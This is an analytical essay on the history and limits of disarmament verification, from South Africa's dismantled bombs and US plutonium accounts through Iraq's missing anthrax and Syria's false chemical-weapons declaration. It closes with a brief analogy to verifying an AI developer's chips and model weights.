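South Africa had decided in advance that inspectors could not ask who abroad had supplied the programme, because the answers might have exposed people and companies to prosecution for breaking sanctions. Inspectors also could not ask about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs, because that might have revealed conventional military secrets. Under a separate agreement, American personnel destroyed many of the country's missile capabilities. According to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, the nuclear dismantling was verified internationally, though only afterwards, and the chemical and biological dismantling was not.

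Kelley wrote in 2023 that the two limits were reasonable and did not hinder the inspectors. His 2020 account is less reassuring. At Somchem, a weapons plant near Cape Town, the hosts refused to identify their computer codes because the codes had come from abroad. In a publicity film the hosts showed them, the inspectors noticed workers winding fibre into tubes for missile bodies, a technique also used to make many modern centrifuges for enriching uranium. They asked to see the workshop, but South Africa refused because centrifuges were outside the agreed scope. Kelley later learned that the country had had a promising centrifuge programme. He writes that its equipment and documents disappeared, and that many South Africans ended up working for the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology to Libya and others.

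The refusal conflicts with the IAEA's statement that its team saw every place it asked to see, and with Kelley's own remark in 2023 that South Africa granted all requests. The agency may not have counted a request that fell outside the agreed scope. Either way, inspectors who accept a narrow scope can confirm everything within it and still miss a closely related programme outside it.

South Africa's open invitation to inspectors still stood. According to the IAEA's record, the agency would have full access to any place associated with the former weapons programme but would have to ask to see other places case by case. The agency also tracked the programme's machine tools and presses. Inspectors had destroyed such equipment in Iraq, but in South Africa they let it go to other factories and then visited them to check that it was being used for peaceful purposes.

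This special oversight ended in 2004. The IAEA sent a mission back to the main sites and to others that could have supported a weapons programme but never had. Its members reinspected equipment, interviewed staff and found no visible nuclear activity at the sites capable of it. Kelley says the oversight was using resources better spent elsewhere, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would want to recreate such primitive bombs.

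By then the agency had lost the evidence. In 1993 it had locked all the team's reports, photographs and notes away in Vienna and had not shared the details with any member state. According to Kelley, people who looked for these records in 2004 found virtually none. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year. Perricos had sent his own notes to the director general's safe and does not know what became of them.

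The loss of these papers already makes it hard to settle basic facts, such as who saw the weapon designs. Perricos recalls that South Africa did not want nuclear weapon experts to see the design, and that it let him examine the records with one companion. Kelley, an American weapons engineer, says he was the only IAEA employee cleared to see the designs and conducted every interview in which they came up. Both men may be describing different parts of the same visit.

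### Keeping evidence or stopping designs from spreading

Kelley draws six lessons from his work in South Africa, Iraq and Libya:

1. Do not destroy evidence before a thorough analysis is possible.
2. Do not give away the rights that a mandate grants, because they are hard to recover. His example is the IAEA's reluctance to use its power to demand special inspections.
3. Choose inspectors with broad industrial experience. In Libya two nuclear inspectors visited a biological weapon plant and could tell only that it was not nuclear.
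4. Protect sensitive information to the standard of classified work. Some inspectors in Iraq showed their hosts secret aerial images to speed things up.
5. Expect that other countries may not accept even a successful disarmament. France and the Soviet Union were both reluctant to take back the uranium they had supplied to Iraq.
6. Protect the inspectors' integrity, because their credibility rests on it. The UN's missile inspectors in Iraq damaged theirs beyond repair when some of them planted sensors that had nothing to do with their mandate.

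South Africa is his main example for the first. He says the IAEA team had to rely on circumstantial evidence because South Africa destroyed its weapons before the team came. In Iraq, inspectors blew up buildings before they had finished studying them. When they later asked what one building had been for, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known, since they had blown it up.

Perricos still had a good reason to burn the papers, because bomb designs spread. Khan's network, for example, supplied Libya with drawings and instructions for a nuclear weapon. The IAEA's director general at first wanted those drawings verifiably destroyed in Libya, but then recognised that they were legal evidence. He agreed to pass them to a state that already had nuclear weapons, which could analyse them without learning to build a bomb. Kelley notes that even then nobody could establish whether they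 were the only copies.

The conflict between preserving evidence and protecting weapon designs is sharper for drawings than for other evidence. Without keeping any bomb drawings, South Africa could have left its disabled parts under seal until inspectors arrived, and the IAEA could have kept a plain list of part numbers and what became of each part. The list would have revealed little about the design and let a later team repeat much of the check.

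*Research on Factor Analysis and Technical Process for Achieving Denuclearization* (Tazaki, Kimura and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, recommends checking weapons while the state dismantles them. Inspectors could then record each part before its destruction and would depend less on the state's own lists. South Africa would have had to admit to its bombs while it still had them, which de Klerk's government was unwilling to do. Inspectors would also have come much closer to working weapon designs, which the IAEA may not pass on to states without nuclear weapons.

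## Why the leading power is harder to check than South Africa

South Africa made its highly enriched uranium in one plant, and the gap in its accounting was enough for at most about two bombs. The state furthest ahead will usually have made far more bomb material, at more sites and over more years. The United States is a useful example because it has published the history of its plutonium, the other main bomb material.

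### The American plutonium accounts

Reactors make plutonium when uranium-238, the common isotope of uranium, absorbs neutrons. The American government first published a plutonium balance in 1996. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012) revised it and covers the period to September 2009.

| Entry | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Made in government reactors | 104.1 |
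| Received from abroad and from industry | 7.6 |
| Used in war and in tests | −3.4 |
| Discarded as waste | −7.8 |
| Consumed in reactors, decayed or sent elsewhere | −2.8 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Stock that the books imply | 97.8 |
| Stock on hand | 95.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.4 |

A gap of 2.4 tonnes is about 2 per cent of all the plutonium the United States acquired, which is respectable for a programme that began in wartime. But it is enough for 300 bombs if each takes 8 kilograms, which the IAEA calls a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. The NNSA, which looks after American warheads, used almost the same rate when it equated 61.5 tonnes with roughly 7,600 weapons (NNSA 2008).

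The true number could be higher. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argued that the IAEA's quantity is about eight times too large. He estimated that a technically advanced state needs only 3 kilograms for a 20-kiloton explosion, which would make 2.4 tonnes enough for 800 such bombs. The gap also exceeds China's 2011 stock of weapon-grade plutonium, estimated at 1.8 tonnes (cited in Wood, Reid and colleagues, *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology*, 2014).

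The missing 300 bombs' worth of plutonium was not necessarily hidden. *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Energy's 1996 report, attributes the gap to poor measurements, material stuck inside equipment, spills and rounding. About 68 per cent of it arose before the late 1960s, when instruments and reactor calculations were less accurate. The sites handling the most plutonium had the largest gaps, which the department took as a sign of measurement error. But this pattern would also fit diversion, since a missing kilogram is hardest to notice at a busy plant.

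The department says it investigated every difference to make sure nobody had stolen material. That should reassure Americans worried about theft, but a foreign rival would suspect the government itself, and the government's own investigation cannot rule that out. The published balance also leaves out plutonium sent to other governments under military agreements and losses by the armed forces, because those figures are still classified.

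As in South Africa, much of the doubt concerns waste. The gap shrank from 2.8 to 2.4 tonnes between the two reports because crews closing down old plants recovered plutonium that had been counted as missing. Over the same period, the department raised its estimate of the plutonium in waste from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes. Most of the increase was newly discarded material. But the department also revised its estimate of the plutonium in waste that Rocky Flats, a bomb-parts factory in Colorado, produced between 1954 and 1970 and sent to Idaho for burial. That estimate rose from about 330 to 1,100 kilograms. If this correction were entered in the balance, the national gap would fall to about 1.6 tonnes, enough for 200 bombs.

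The correction is plausible. Instruments of the 1950s and 1960s measured waste containers badly, and the revision lowered the figures for 1967 and 1968 while raising the others. Lowering any figures would have been unnecessary if the aim were only to close the gap. Still, the department warns that its waste figures are very uncertain. An outside estimate in the Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* puts the plutonium discarded by 2009 at 12.7 tonnes. That differs from the department's estimate by 3 tonnes, more than the whole gap the waste is supposed to explain.

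Better bookkeeping would help, but probably not enough. Reducing the error in the American account to one bomb's worth of plutonium, 8 kilograms, would mean accounting for 111.7 tonnes to within about 0.007 per cent. Cochran puts the normal inventory difference of a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel at 0.5 to 1 per cent of the plutonium it processes. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 800 kilograms of plutonium, would therefore have an annual difference of 4 to 8 kilograms, or up to one bomb's worth. A plant ten times larger, run just as carefully, would have an annual difference of five to ten bombs' worth.

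### Measuring production from reactor graphite

An inspector who distrusts a plant's operating records needs evidence that the record keepers did not produce. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, warned that insiders could invent a self-consistent but false operating history, and that someone could alter recent records, probably kept in computer files, without leaving a trace. He proposed measuring the plants themselves, an approach now known as nuclear archaeology.

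Many reactors built to make plutonium have a core of graphite blocks, which slow the neutrons so that the uranium absorbs them more readily. Operators replace the fuel many times, but the graphite stays. It contains traces of other elements, such as calcium and nickel, and occasionally one of their atoms absorbs a neutron and becomes a rare radioactive isotope. The useful isotopes last for tens of thousands of years, so their amount keeps a running total of the neutrons. As long as only a small share of the atoms has changed,

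share of atoms changed ≈ σ × Φ

where σ measures how readily the atom absorbs a neutron, which laboratories know well, and Φ is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. For the common isotope calcium-40, σ is 0.41 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. By Fetter's estimate, Φ would be at least about 10²² in a reactor that had run half the time for forty years, so some 0.4 per cent of its calcium-40 would have become calcium-41. A reactor that had made only one batch of plutonium would show about a hundredth of that. Inspectors would take samples at several dozen points in the core and use a computer model of the reactor to convert the neutron count into plutonium.

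Fetter expected the method to be accurate to about 10 per cent. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory then developed it and tested it at full scale in 1995–96 on Trawsfynydd, a commercial power reactor in Wales. Wood and his co-authors, who work at the laboratory, report a standard error below 2 per cent for a graphite reactor whose design is well known. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013), a study of another way to monitor reactors, gives a range of 1 to 5 per cent but relies on the same laboratory's experiments.

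Wood and colleagues also calculated how precisely the method could estimate plutonium production in Russia, which had published no official production history. Thirteen Russian reactors had made an estimated 145 tonnes. The team assumed an error of about 3.2 per cent for each reactor, including losses when plants separated the plutonium from the fuel. Because errors at separate reactors partly cancel out, the error on the total was only 1 per cent. A larger programme can therefore have a smaller percentage error, provided that the errors are independent. But one standard error is still 1,454 kilograms, enough for about 180 bombs, and two are enough for about 360. An independent estimate based on outsiders' knowledge of the reactors' history had an uncertainty of 8 tonnes, enough for 1,000 bombs.

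The error also does not shrink with the arsenal. If a country destroys nine-tenths of its plutonium under perfect supervision, the doubt about how much it first made is as large as before, but the remaining stock is much smaller. Wood and colleagues modelled a Russia that disposed of all its weapon plutonium by 2050. With existing estimates, outsiders could not have dated the point when the stock reached zero to within a decade. Measuring the graphite in every reactor would have narrowed the uncertainty to about three years.

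Reactors can use their spare neutrons to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts nuclear explosions, as well as plutonium, so the neutron count alone cannot show how much of each they made. Fetter thought this was mainly a problem for reactors that use heavy water instead of graphite. The United States had five of these, at Savannah River in South Carolina, and they made 36.1 of the 103.4 tonnes of plutonium from its production reactors, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions*. By 2012, tests of nuclear archaeology on heavy-water reactors had reached only the proof-of-principle stage. In 2014, Wood and colleagues wrote that no government had yet formally used the method, even for graphite reactors.

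They knew of no comparable method for HEU. Fetter had suggested examining a third isotope, U-234, in the waste from enrichment plants. A plant that makes HEU leaves slightly less U-234 behind than one that makes reactor fuel, and the ratio of U-235 to U-234 in the waste differs by 10 to 12 per cent. But the U-234 in natural ore can vary by more than 10 per cent, so inspectors would need to know where the ore came from. The best outside estimate of Russia's HEU stock was 737 tonnes, with an uncertainty of 120 tonnes either way, enough for thousands of bombs.

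Size does give inspectors one advantage, because hiding more material leaves more evidence. By Fetter's figures, producing about 5.5 kilograms of HEU creates a tonne of waste. A government that concealed a tenth of a 740-tonne stock would also have to explain more than 13,000 tonnes of waste. If it concealed only enough for one bomb, 25 kilograms, it would have to explain less than five tonnes. Inspectors could reasonably hope to rule out a large hidden arsenal in a leading nuclear power, but not a small one.

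### What governments conceded in 1955

Diplomats saw the difficulty long before anyone measured graphite. After 1946 the Soviet Union kept calling for a ban on nuclear weapons. Clemens and Griffiths, in a study for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Arms Control Project, date a shift in its public position to September 1954. On 10 May 1955 it presented a new plan at the UN disarmament talks in London. The plan still ended in a complete ban, but it acknowledged that there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for making atomic and hydrogen bombs in secret. This admission applies even more strongly to bombs a country has already made, because hiding them doesn't require hiding a factory.

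The Soviet Union offered control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where inspectors could have spotted an army preparing to attack but could not have counted bombs. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries photograph each other's territory from the air. This plan, too, was meant only to make a surprise attack harder. Neither side's inspectors would have tried to establish that the other had no nuclear weapons left.

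The new approach was also disputed. In the House of Commons that November, the Labour MP William Warbey asked what still separated the two sides, since the Soviet Union had accepted Western ceilings on armed forces and had gone a long way towards accepting inspection. Harold Macmillan, the foreign secretary, replied that the Soviet Union had not agreed to adequate control (Hansard, 1955). At a foreign ministers' meeting that autumn, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, admitted the technical difficulties of control but argued that an agreement condemning nuclear weapons would build confidence anyway, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings*. He objected that aerial photography would be enormously expensive and would not guarantee against surprise attack without posts on the ground.

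In December a speaker in the United Nations' *First Committee, 807th Meeting* (1955) described a new approach to disarmament, based on the technical difficulty of supervising the elimination of nuclear weapons. The speaker said this approach had become the main source of controversy in the second part of the year. Eight days later the General Assembly voted 56 to 7, against Soviet opposition, to give priority to the two warning schemes and to whatever disarmament measures governments could already safeguard. Agreement was slow even on these. In March 1956 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal to try aerial inspection over a strip of each country, and proposed stopping hydrogen bomb tests without waiting for a wider agreement.

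Nuclear tests were a better subject for a treaty than stockpiles because other countries could detect most of them from abroad. Underground tests were the exception, as seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven. He argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than a technical finding. The treaty reached later that year did not cover underground tests.

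### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return because his advisers had concluded that the weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Over the next few years, with no foreign inspectors watching, workers destroyed the stocks and the government converted part of the army's main biological laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to cancer research.

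The announcement was almost entirely true, but in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the order. Although this was not a weapons programme, it meant that even the White House had been wrong for five years about whether the destruction was complete.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that used medical research as cover for weapons work, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments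 learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and emigrated to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's claim to have ended the American biological weapons programme. They assumed the Americans had only hidden their work more carefully. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured the former American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw that they could not have been making weapons. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat and historian, has argued that the United States itself encouraged the suspicion by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret programme.

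Alibek is a good witness to what people inside the programme thought, but he joined it in 1975, after the expansion had begun, so he has no first-hand knowledge of why the leadership ordered it. Funding was another motive. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, had urged the government to use the new techniques of genetic engineering for weapons, which would also bring money to a neglected field. Everyone whose budget depended on the Soviet programme benefited from the belief that the Americans had a secret one. The Soviet Union also had biological weapons before 1969, and could have kept them whether or not it believed Nixon.

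The evidence fits a mixture of motives, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. The motive matters because inspections in 1970 might have reassured a Soviet leadership that feared American cheating, but would not have restrained one that saw a chance to get ahead. Inspections would also have been difficult to carry out. Daley cites research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who point out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the surrounding plant may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Later negotiations to add a verification protocol to the convention failed, partly over commercial confidentiality and defensive research.

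### A leader in AI

An AI leader would pose similar problems. Daley thinks that monitoring large training clusters is promising, but that an inspector who looks closely enough to tell permitted work from forbidden work may learn how the developer runs its most valuable process. The largest developer has the most sites to inspect and the most to lose from inspection. It would also have more machines to account for, and a gap of 2 per cent, like the one in the American plutonium account, would leave 20,000 chips unexplained in a fleet of a million. Rivals who want to catch up might doubt an honest account anyway, as Soviet officials did. Model weights are harder to check than plutonium in one respect, because a developer that secretly keeps one copy out of a thousand still has the whole model, whereas a state that secretly keeps 2 per cent of its plutonium has only 2 per cent of its former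 arsenal.

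## What was never declared: Iraq and Syria

South Africa's government wanted its inspectors to succeed. Iraq accepted inspection in 1991 after losing a war, and Syria accepted it in 2013 to avoid American air strikes. Both governments lied to the inspectors. Iraq had destroyed nearly all its banned weapons but could not prove it, while Syria gave up a large stock of chemicals but did not declare other parts of its programme. Inspectors spent years on the gaps in each government's account and could not explain them until that government had fallen.

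### Iraq's secret destruction of 1991

In April 1991 the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the Gulf War ceasefire. Iraq had to declare its chemical and biological weapons, nuclear material and longer-range missiles, and let international inspectors destroy or remove them. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

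Iraq declared some of its chemical weapons and missiles and denied having any biological ones. That summer its officials secretly destroyed much of what they had left out, with no inspectors present and few records linking quantities to dates and places. In 1992 Iraq admitted secretly destroying missiles and chemical munitions. It did not admit to making biological agents for weapons until July 1995, after UNSCOM had learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria. A month later Hussein Kamel, the minister who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large archive and admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

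Kelley's first lesson was not to destroy evidence before anyone can study it, and Iraq destroyed evidence on a large scale. If its officials had let UNSCOM count the weapons first, they would have had a signed record of every bomb. Instead they had pits full of fragments and the memories of the men who dug the pits. Because Iraq had made false declarations before, nobody was inclined to trust those memories.

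UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. The following year, a panel of experts reviewing the results for the UN concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated", according to the Arms Control Association, but that important issues remained and Iraq might rebuild if inspectors stayed out. The inspectors stayed out until November 2002, when a successor body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), entered Iraq and took over UNSCOM's open questions. It was led by Hans Blix, the former director general of the IAEA.

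### The missing anthrax

Anthrax was among the hardest of these questions. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of the bacterium in liquid form and had disposed of it in the summer of 1991 at Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant. To check this, inspectors had to fill in a simple account:

anthrax unaccounted for = amount made − amount used up − amount shown to be destroyed

A material balance for anthrax resembles the uranium balance in South Africa but is much weaker, because bacteria multiply. The yield depends on the amount of growth medium, how long the fermenters ran and how well each batch went. In January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had left some 650 kilograms of imported medium out of its latest declaration, enough for about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Iraq maintained that production had stopped at the end of 1990, but an Iraqi who had worked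 on biological agents later told American investigators that it continued until mid-January 1991, the day before the war began. UNSCOM had also found anthrax in two fermenters and a mobile tank at a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant, which suggested a second production site.

The amount destroyed was no easier to establish. UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles, to give UN VX and anthrax details* (2003) reports that in early March 2003 Iraq told UNMOVIC it would propose a way to measure how much anthrax and VX, a nerve agent, it had destroyed, by working backwards from residues in the soil. Blix replied that the results would be open to interpretation and that, even if they were accurate, inspectors would still have to find out how much Iraq had made. Iraqi teams were also digging up old destruction sites, and a presidential adviser announced that they had found pieces of filled bombs,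 according to Arab News' *Iraq Disarmament Progresses as US Weighs Its War Options* (2003). Blix thought inspectors could at best count the bombs the Iraqis had blown up at that site, which would not tell them how many there had been.

On 6 March UNMOVIC finished *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a 173-page working document that grouped the open questions into about thirty clusters. The inspectors thought it highly probable that the destruction at Al Hakam had not happened as Iraq described. They presumed that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had survived and might still exist. That is more than Iraq said it had ever made, so the inspectors had rejected its account of production as well as its account of destruction.

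Blix had warned the Council in February against assuming that weapons existed just because they were unaccounted for. In his speech of 7 March, published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, he asked for credible accounts or, if any weapons remained, the weapons themselves. Where documents were missing, he hoped to interview the people who had carried out the destruction, many of whom Iraq had recently named. He expected the main remaining tasks to take "not years, nor weeks, but months", according to Scoop's *Blix welcomes accelerated cooperation by Iraq, but says unresolved issues remain*. The American-led invasion began less than two weeks later.

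The occupying powers then sent in the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people under CIA direction that could go anywhere and question prisoners. It found no stockpiles. Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reported that the group's head, Charles Duelfer, told a Senate committee in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks after the 1991 war. In its published findings, the group judged that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991". It was more cautious about the bulk biological agent, judging that Iraq had probably destroyed what was left in 1991 and 1992, but it had no evidence that could document complete destruction. After eighteen months of unrestricted access, the group had shown that there was no arsenal but could not account for every litre of agent.

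A partial explanation came the next year. Rihab Taha, who had led work on Iraq's biological weapons, told American interrogators that her team had dumped the anthrax in 1991 near the gates of one of Saddam Hussein's palaces, according to The Washington Times (2005). She had never told the UN's inspectors because she was afraid of how he would react. She was a prisoner when she gave this account, and it served her interests, but it fits the evidence better than either side's version from 2003. If it is true, UNMOVIC was right that Iraq's story about Al Hakam was false, but wrong to presume from this that the anthrax had survived. Iraq's proposed soil tests would have made matters worse, because tests at the declared site could not have found anthrax dumped elsewhere, and the shortfall would have looked like proof of a hidden stock.

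### Why the nuclear file closed better

The day after UNMOVIC finished its list, Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, told the Security Council that after 218 inspections at 141 sites his inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". They had also investigated the main allegations, and found that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to import were unlikely to be for uranium centrifuges and that documents describing a purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

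The IAEA had an easier task. Iraq's only significant stock of bomb material was reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied under safeguards, so the agency could compare what it found with the suppliers' figures. The agency had removed all of this fuel by early 1994. According to the Arms Control Association, in February 1999 the agency saw no sign that Iraq still held a meaningful amount of weapon-usable material or could produce much itself. Replacing the material would have taken an enrichment plant or a reactor, both of which are large and depend on equipment that few countries sell. Anthrax, by contrast, can be grown from a small sample in equipment that is also used to make vaccine.

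The IAEA also had less history to reconstruct than UNSCOM. Iraq's nuclear programme never made enough material for a bomb, so officials had no bombs or bomb cores to destroy in secret. The paper record was better too. In September 1991 inspectors seized thousands of pages about the programme from offices in Baghdad, and stayed in a car park for four days when Iraqi guards would not let them leave with the papers. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of large quantities of chemical weapons and missiles, but had much more difficulty than the IAEA accounting for Iraq's past efforts.

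The two bodies were also answering different questions. ElBaradei reported on whether Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Blix had to report on what had become of weapons that Iraq made before 1991, so any gap in the old records counted against Iraq. UNMOVIC might have had a more reassuring answer if it had asked only whether Iraq was making anthrax in 2003. The IAEA could not have closed its file if it had insisted on tracing every component of the old programme. In June 2003 an Iraqi centrifuge scientist, Mahdi Obeidi, gave American officials a set of drawings and a few key centrifuge parts that the inspectors had missed. He had kept them buried in his garden since 1991. The parts could not have enriched a useful amount of uranium, so ElBaradei's finding stands, but they would have shortened the time Iraq needed to start again. The IAEA had cautioned in 1999 that it could not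 verify with absolute certainty that Iraq had nothing prohibited, because material and equipment can be hidden.

### Syria's declaration

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Syria denied responsibility. Under pressure from Russia and the threat of American air strikes, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. The treaty bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects member states.

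Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab affairs, 41 facilities at 23 sites. The full declaration is secret. The chemicals were shipped abroad in 2014 and have all since been destroyed. The OPCW has also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. In July 2014 John Kerry, the American secretary of state, said that the deal "got 100 percent of the chemical weapons out".

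The OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, which was almost no evidence that the declaration was complete. Within months, OPCW inspectors had begun to doubt that it was, and they set up a Declaration Assessment Team to go through the gaps with Syrian officials. Syria responded by amending its declaration, each time admitting that the previous version had been wrong. By September 2021 it had made 17 amendments, and 20 issues were still open, according to Al-Bab (2021).

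Most of the issues arose from traces that did not fit the declared history. For example, Syria denied that it had ever used one facility for chemical weapons, but the OPCW judged from samples and other evidence that workers there had made nerve agents or loaded them into weapons (Al-Bab, 2020). The OPCW (2024) also reported that samples from 2019 to 2023 showed unexpected signs of undeclared research, production, storage or weapon-filling. Inspectors kept asking for explanations that they could check scientifically. In 2021 Syria told them that Israeli missiles had hit a declared former production site and destroyed two gas cylinders that were evidence from an earlier attack. It then ignored three letters asking for details. In September 2024, eleven years after the first declaration, inspectors received original production logs from one of the declared plants.

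The evidence from the battlefield was harder to dismiss. In March and April 2017, almost three years after the last declared chemicals had left the country, government jets dropped sarin on the towns of Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, so the government must have had sarin. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

### What inspectors found after Assad

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and OPCW teams began visiting sites in March 2025 with the new authorities' help. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), seven of the 26 issues raised since 2014 had been resolved by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of agents and munitions. The OPCW also had information on more than 100 locations that may have been involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 that Syria had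 declared.

By then the teams had visited more than 20 locations, and at least four looked as if Syria should have declared them. Samples from rotting buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. In May, inspectors found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared sites near the coast and in the centre of the country. The bombs were the type dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets were the type fired at Ghouta, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026).

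The new government amended the declaration in June. It added a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, as Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* reports. The OPCW's executive council restored Syria's rights in July, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

These finds prove that the 2013 declaration was false, but they are smaller than the headlines suggested. An American diplomat told the Security Council that the bombs were empty and that the weapons awaiting destruction were in Category 3, the treaty's class for unfilled munitions and related equipment, according to Anews' *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (2026). Empty bombs show that someone kept the means of delivery, but not how much agent there was or where the rest of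 it went. The OPCW has not announced finding a large stock of sarin. Assad's forces may have used up their sarin, destroyed it or moved it, or it may still be somewhere inspectors have not reached.

The disorder after the government fell has made the search harder. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders vanished from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported them to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. Security concerns forced inspectors to leave the country for several weeks in the spring of 2026. At a Security Council meeting in June, Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly, according to UN News. Several armed groups have held Syrian territory, so it is fair to ask who controlled a site before attributing a find there to Assad. But the objection applies more to individual finds than to the whole pattern, because the munitions match those used in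 earlier attacks and inspectors can check them against documents and with former staff. France's delegate thought the discoveries were only beginning to show how much Syria had hidden.

According to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, the government had handed over more than 100,000 documents by October, but its foreign minister said that minefields, damaged sites and records that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed were slowing the work. In early November inspectors identified more equipment, probably for producing or using chemical weapons, according to SANA, the Syrian state news agency. The OPCW has begun a comprehensive reassessment of the whole programme, with a new inventory of sites, munitions and equipment, after twelve years of corrections failed to make the old declaration reliable.

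### What a clean search proves

Many governments therefore did not believe Iraq when it had almost no banned weapons, while some politicians and commentators made the opposite error and assumed that Syria had no chemical weapons left once its declared chemicals were removed. Both groups had to decide what to conclude from a search that had found no stockpile, and a short formula shows how strongly such a search suggests that none exists.

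Let p now be the chance, judged before the search, that the state is hiding something, and let d be the chance that the search would find it if it were there. Imagine 1,000 states in the same position, with p at 20 per cent and d at 80 per cent. Two hundred of them are hiding something. The search catches 160 and misses 40. The 800 honest states also come up clean, so 840 states pass, and 40 of them are cheating. The remaining chance of concealment is 40 in 840, or about 5 per cent. In general:

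remaining chance = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The table gives the result for other starting points.

| Chance of concealment before the search (p) | d = 20% | d = 50% | d = 80% | d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 17% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 64% | 31% |

A rival that sees a 20 per cent chance that something is hidden, and needs to be 99 per cent sure that nothing is, would want a search with a d of about 96 per cent. Two independent searches, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, would lower the remaining chance from 20 per cent to 1 per cent if both found nothing. In practice the second team usually works from the same tips and list of suspect places as the first, so both will miss anything those sources leave out.

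Two governments can also reasonably disagree after the same search finds nothing. If the search lowers one government's estimate of the chance of concealment from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, another that started at 90 per cent will still think concealment more likely than not. The argument over Iraq in early 2003 went roughly this way.

Estimating p mostly means judging the state's record and motives. Iraq had denied its biological programme for four years, which was a good reason to start with a high p. The estimate also depends on what the state might be hiding. In early 2002 American intelligence agencies agreed that war, inspections and later strikes had destroyed most of Iraq's banned weapons, according to a review by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. Analysts had no reliable information on whether Iraq was making or stockpiling chemical weapons, but they believed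 it had kept the equipment, ingredients and expertise to start again. Having weapons and being able to make them again are separate claims, and each needs its own p. The Iraq Survey Group later judged that Saddam did want to recreate his weapons once sanctions had ended, chiefly because of Iran, so analysts who suspected this were right even where they were wrong about his stocks.

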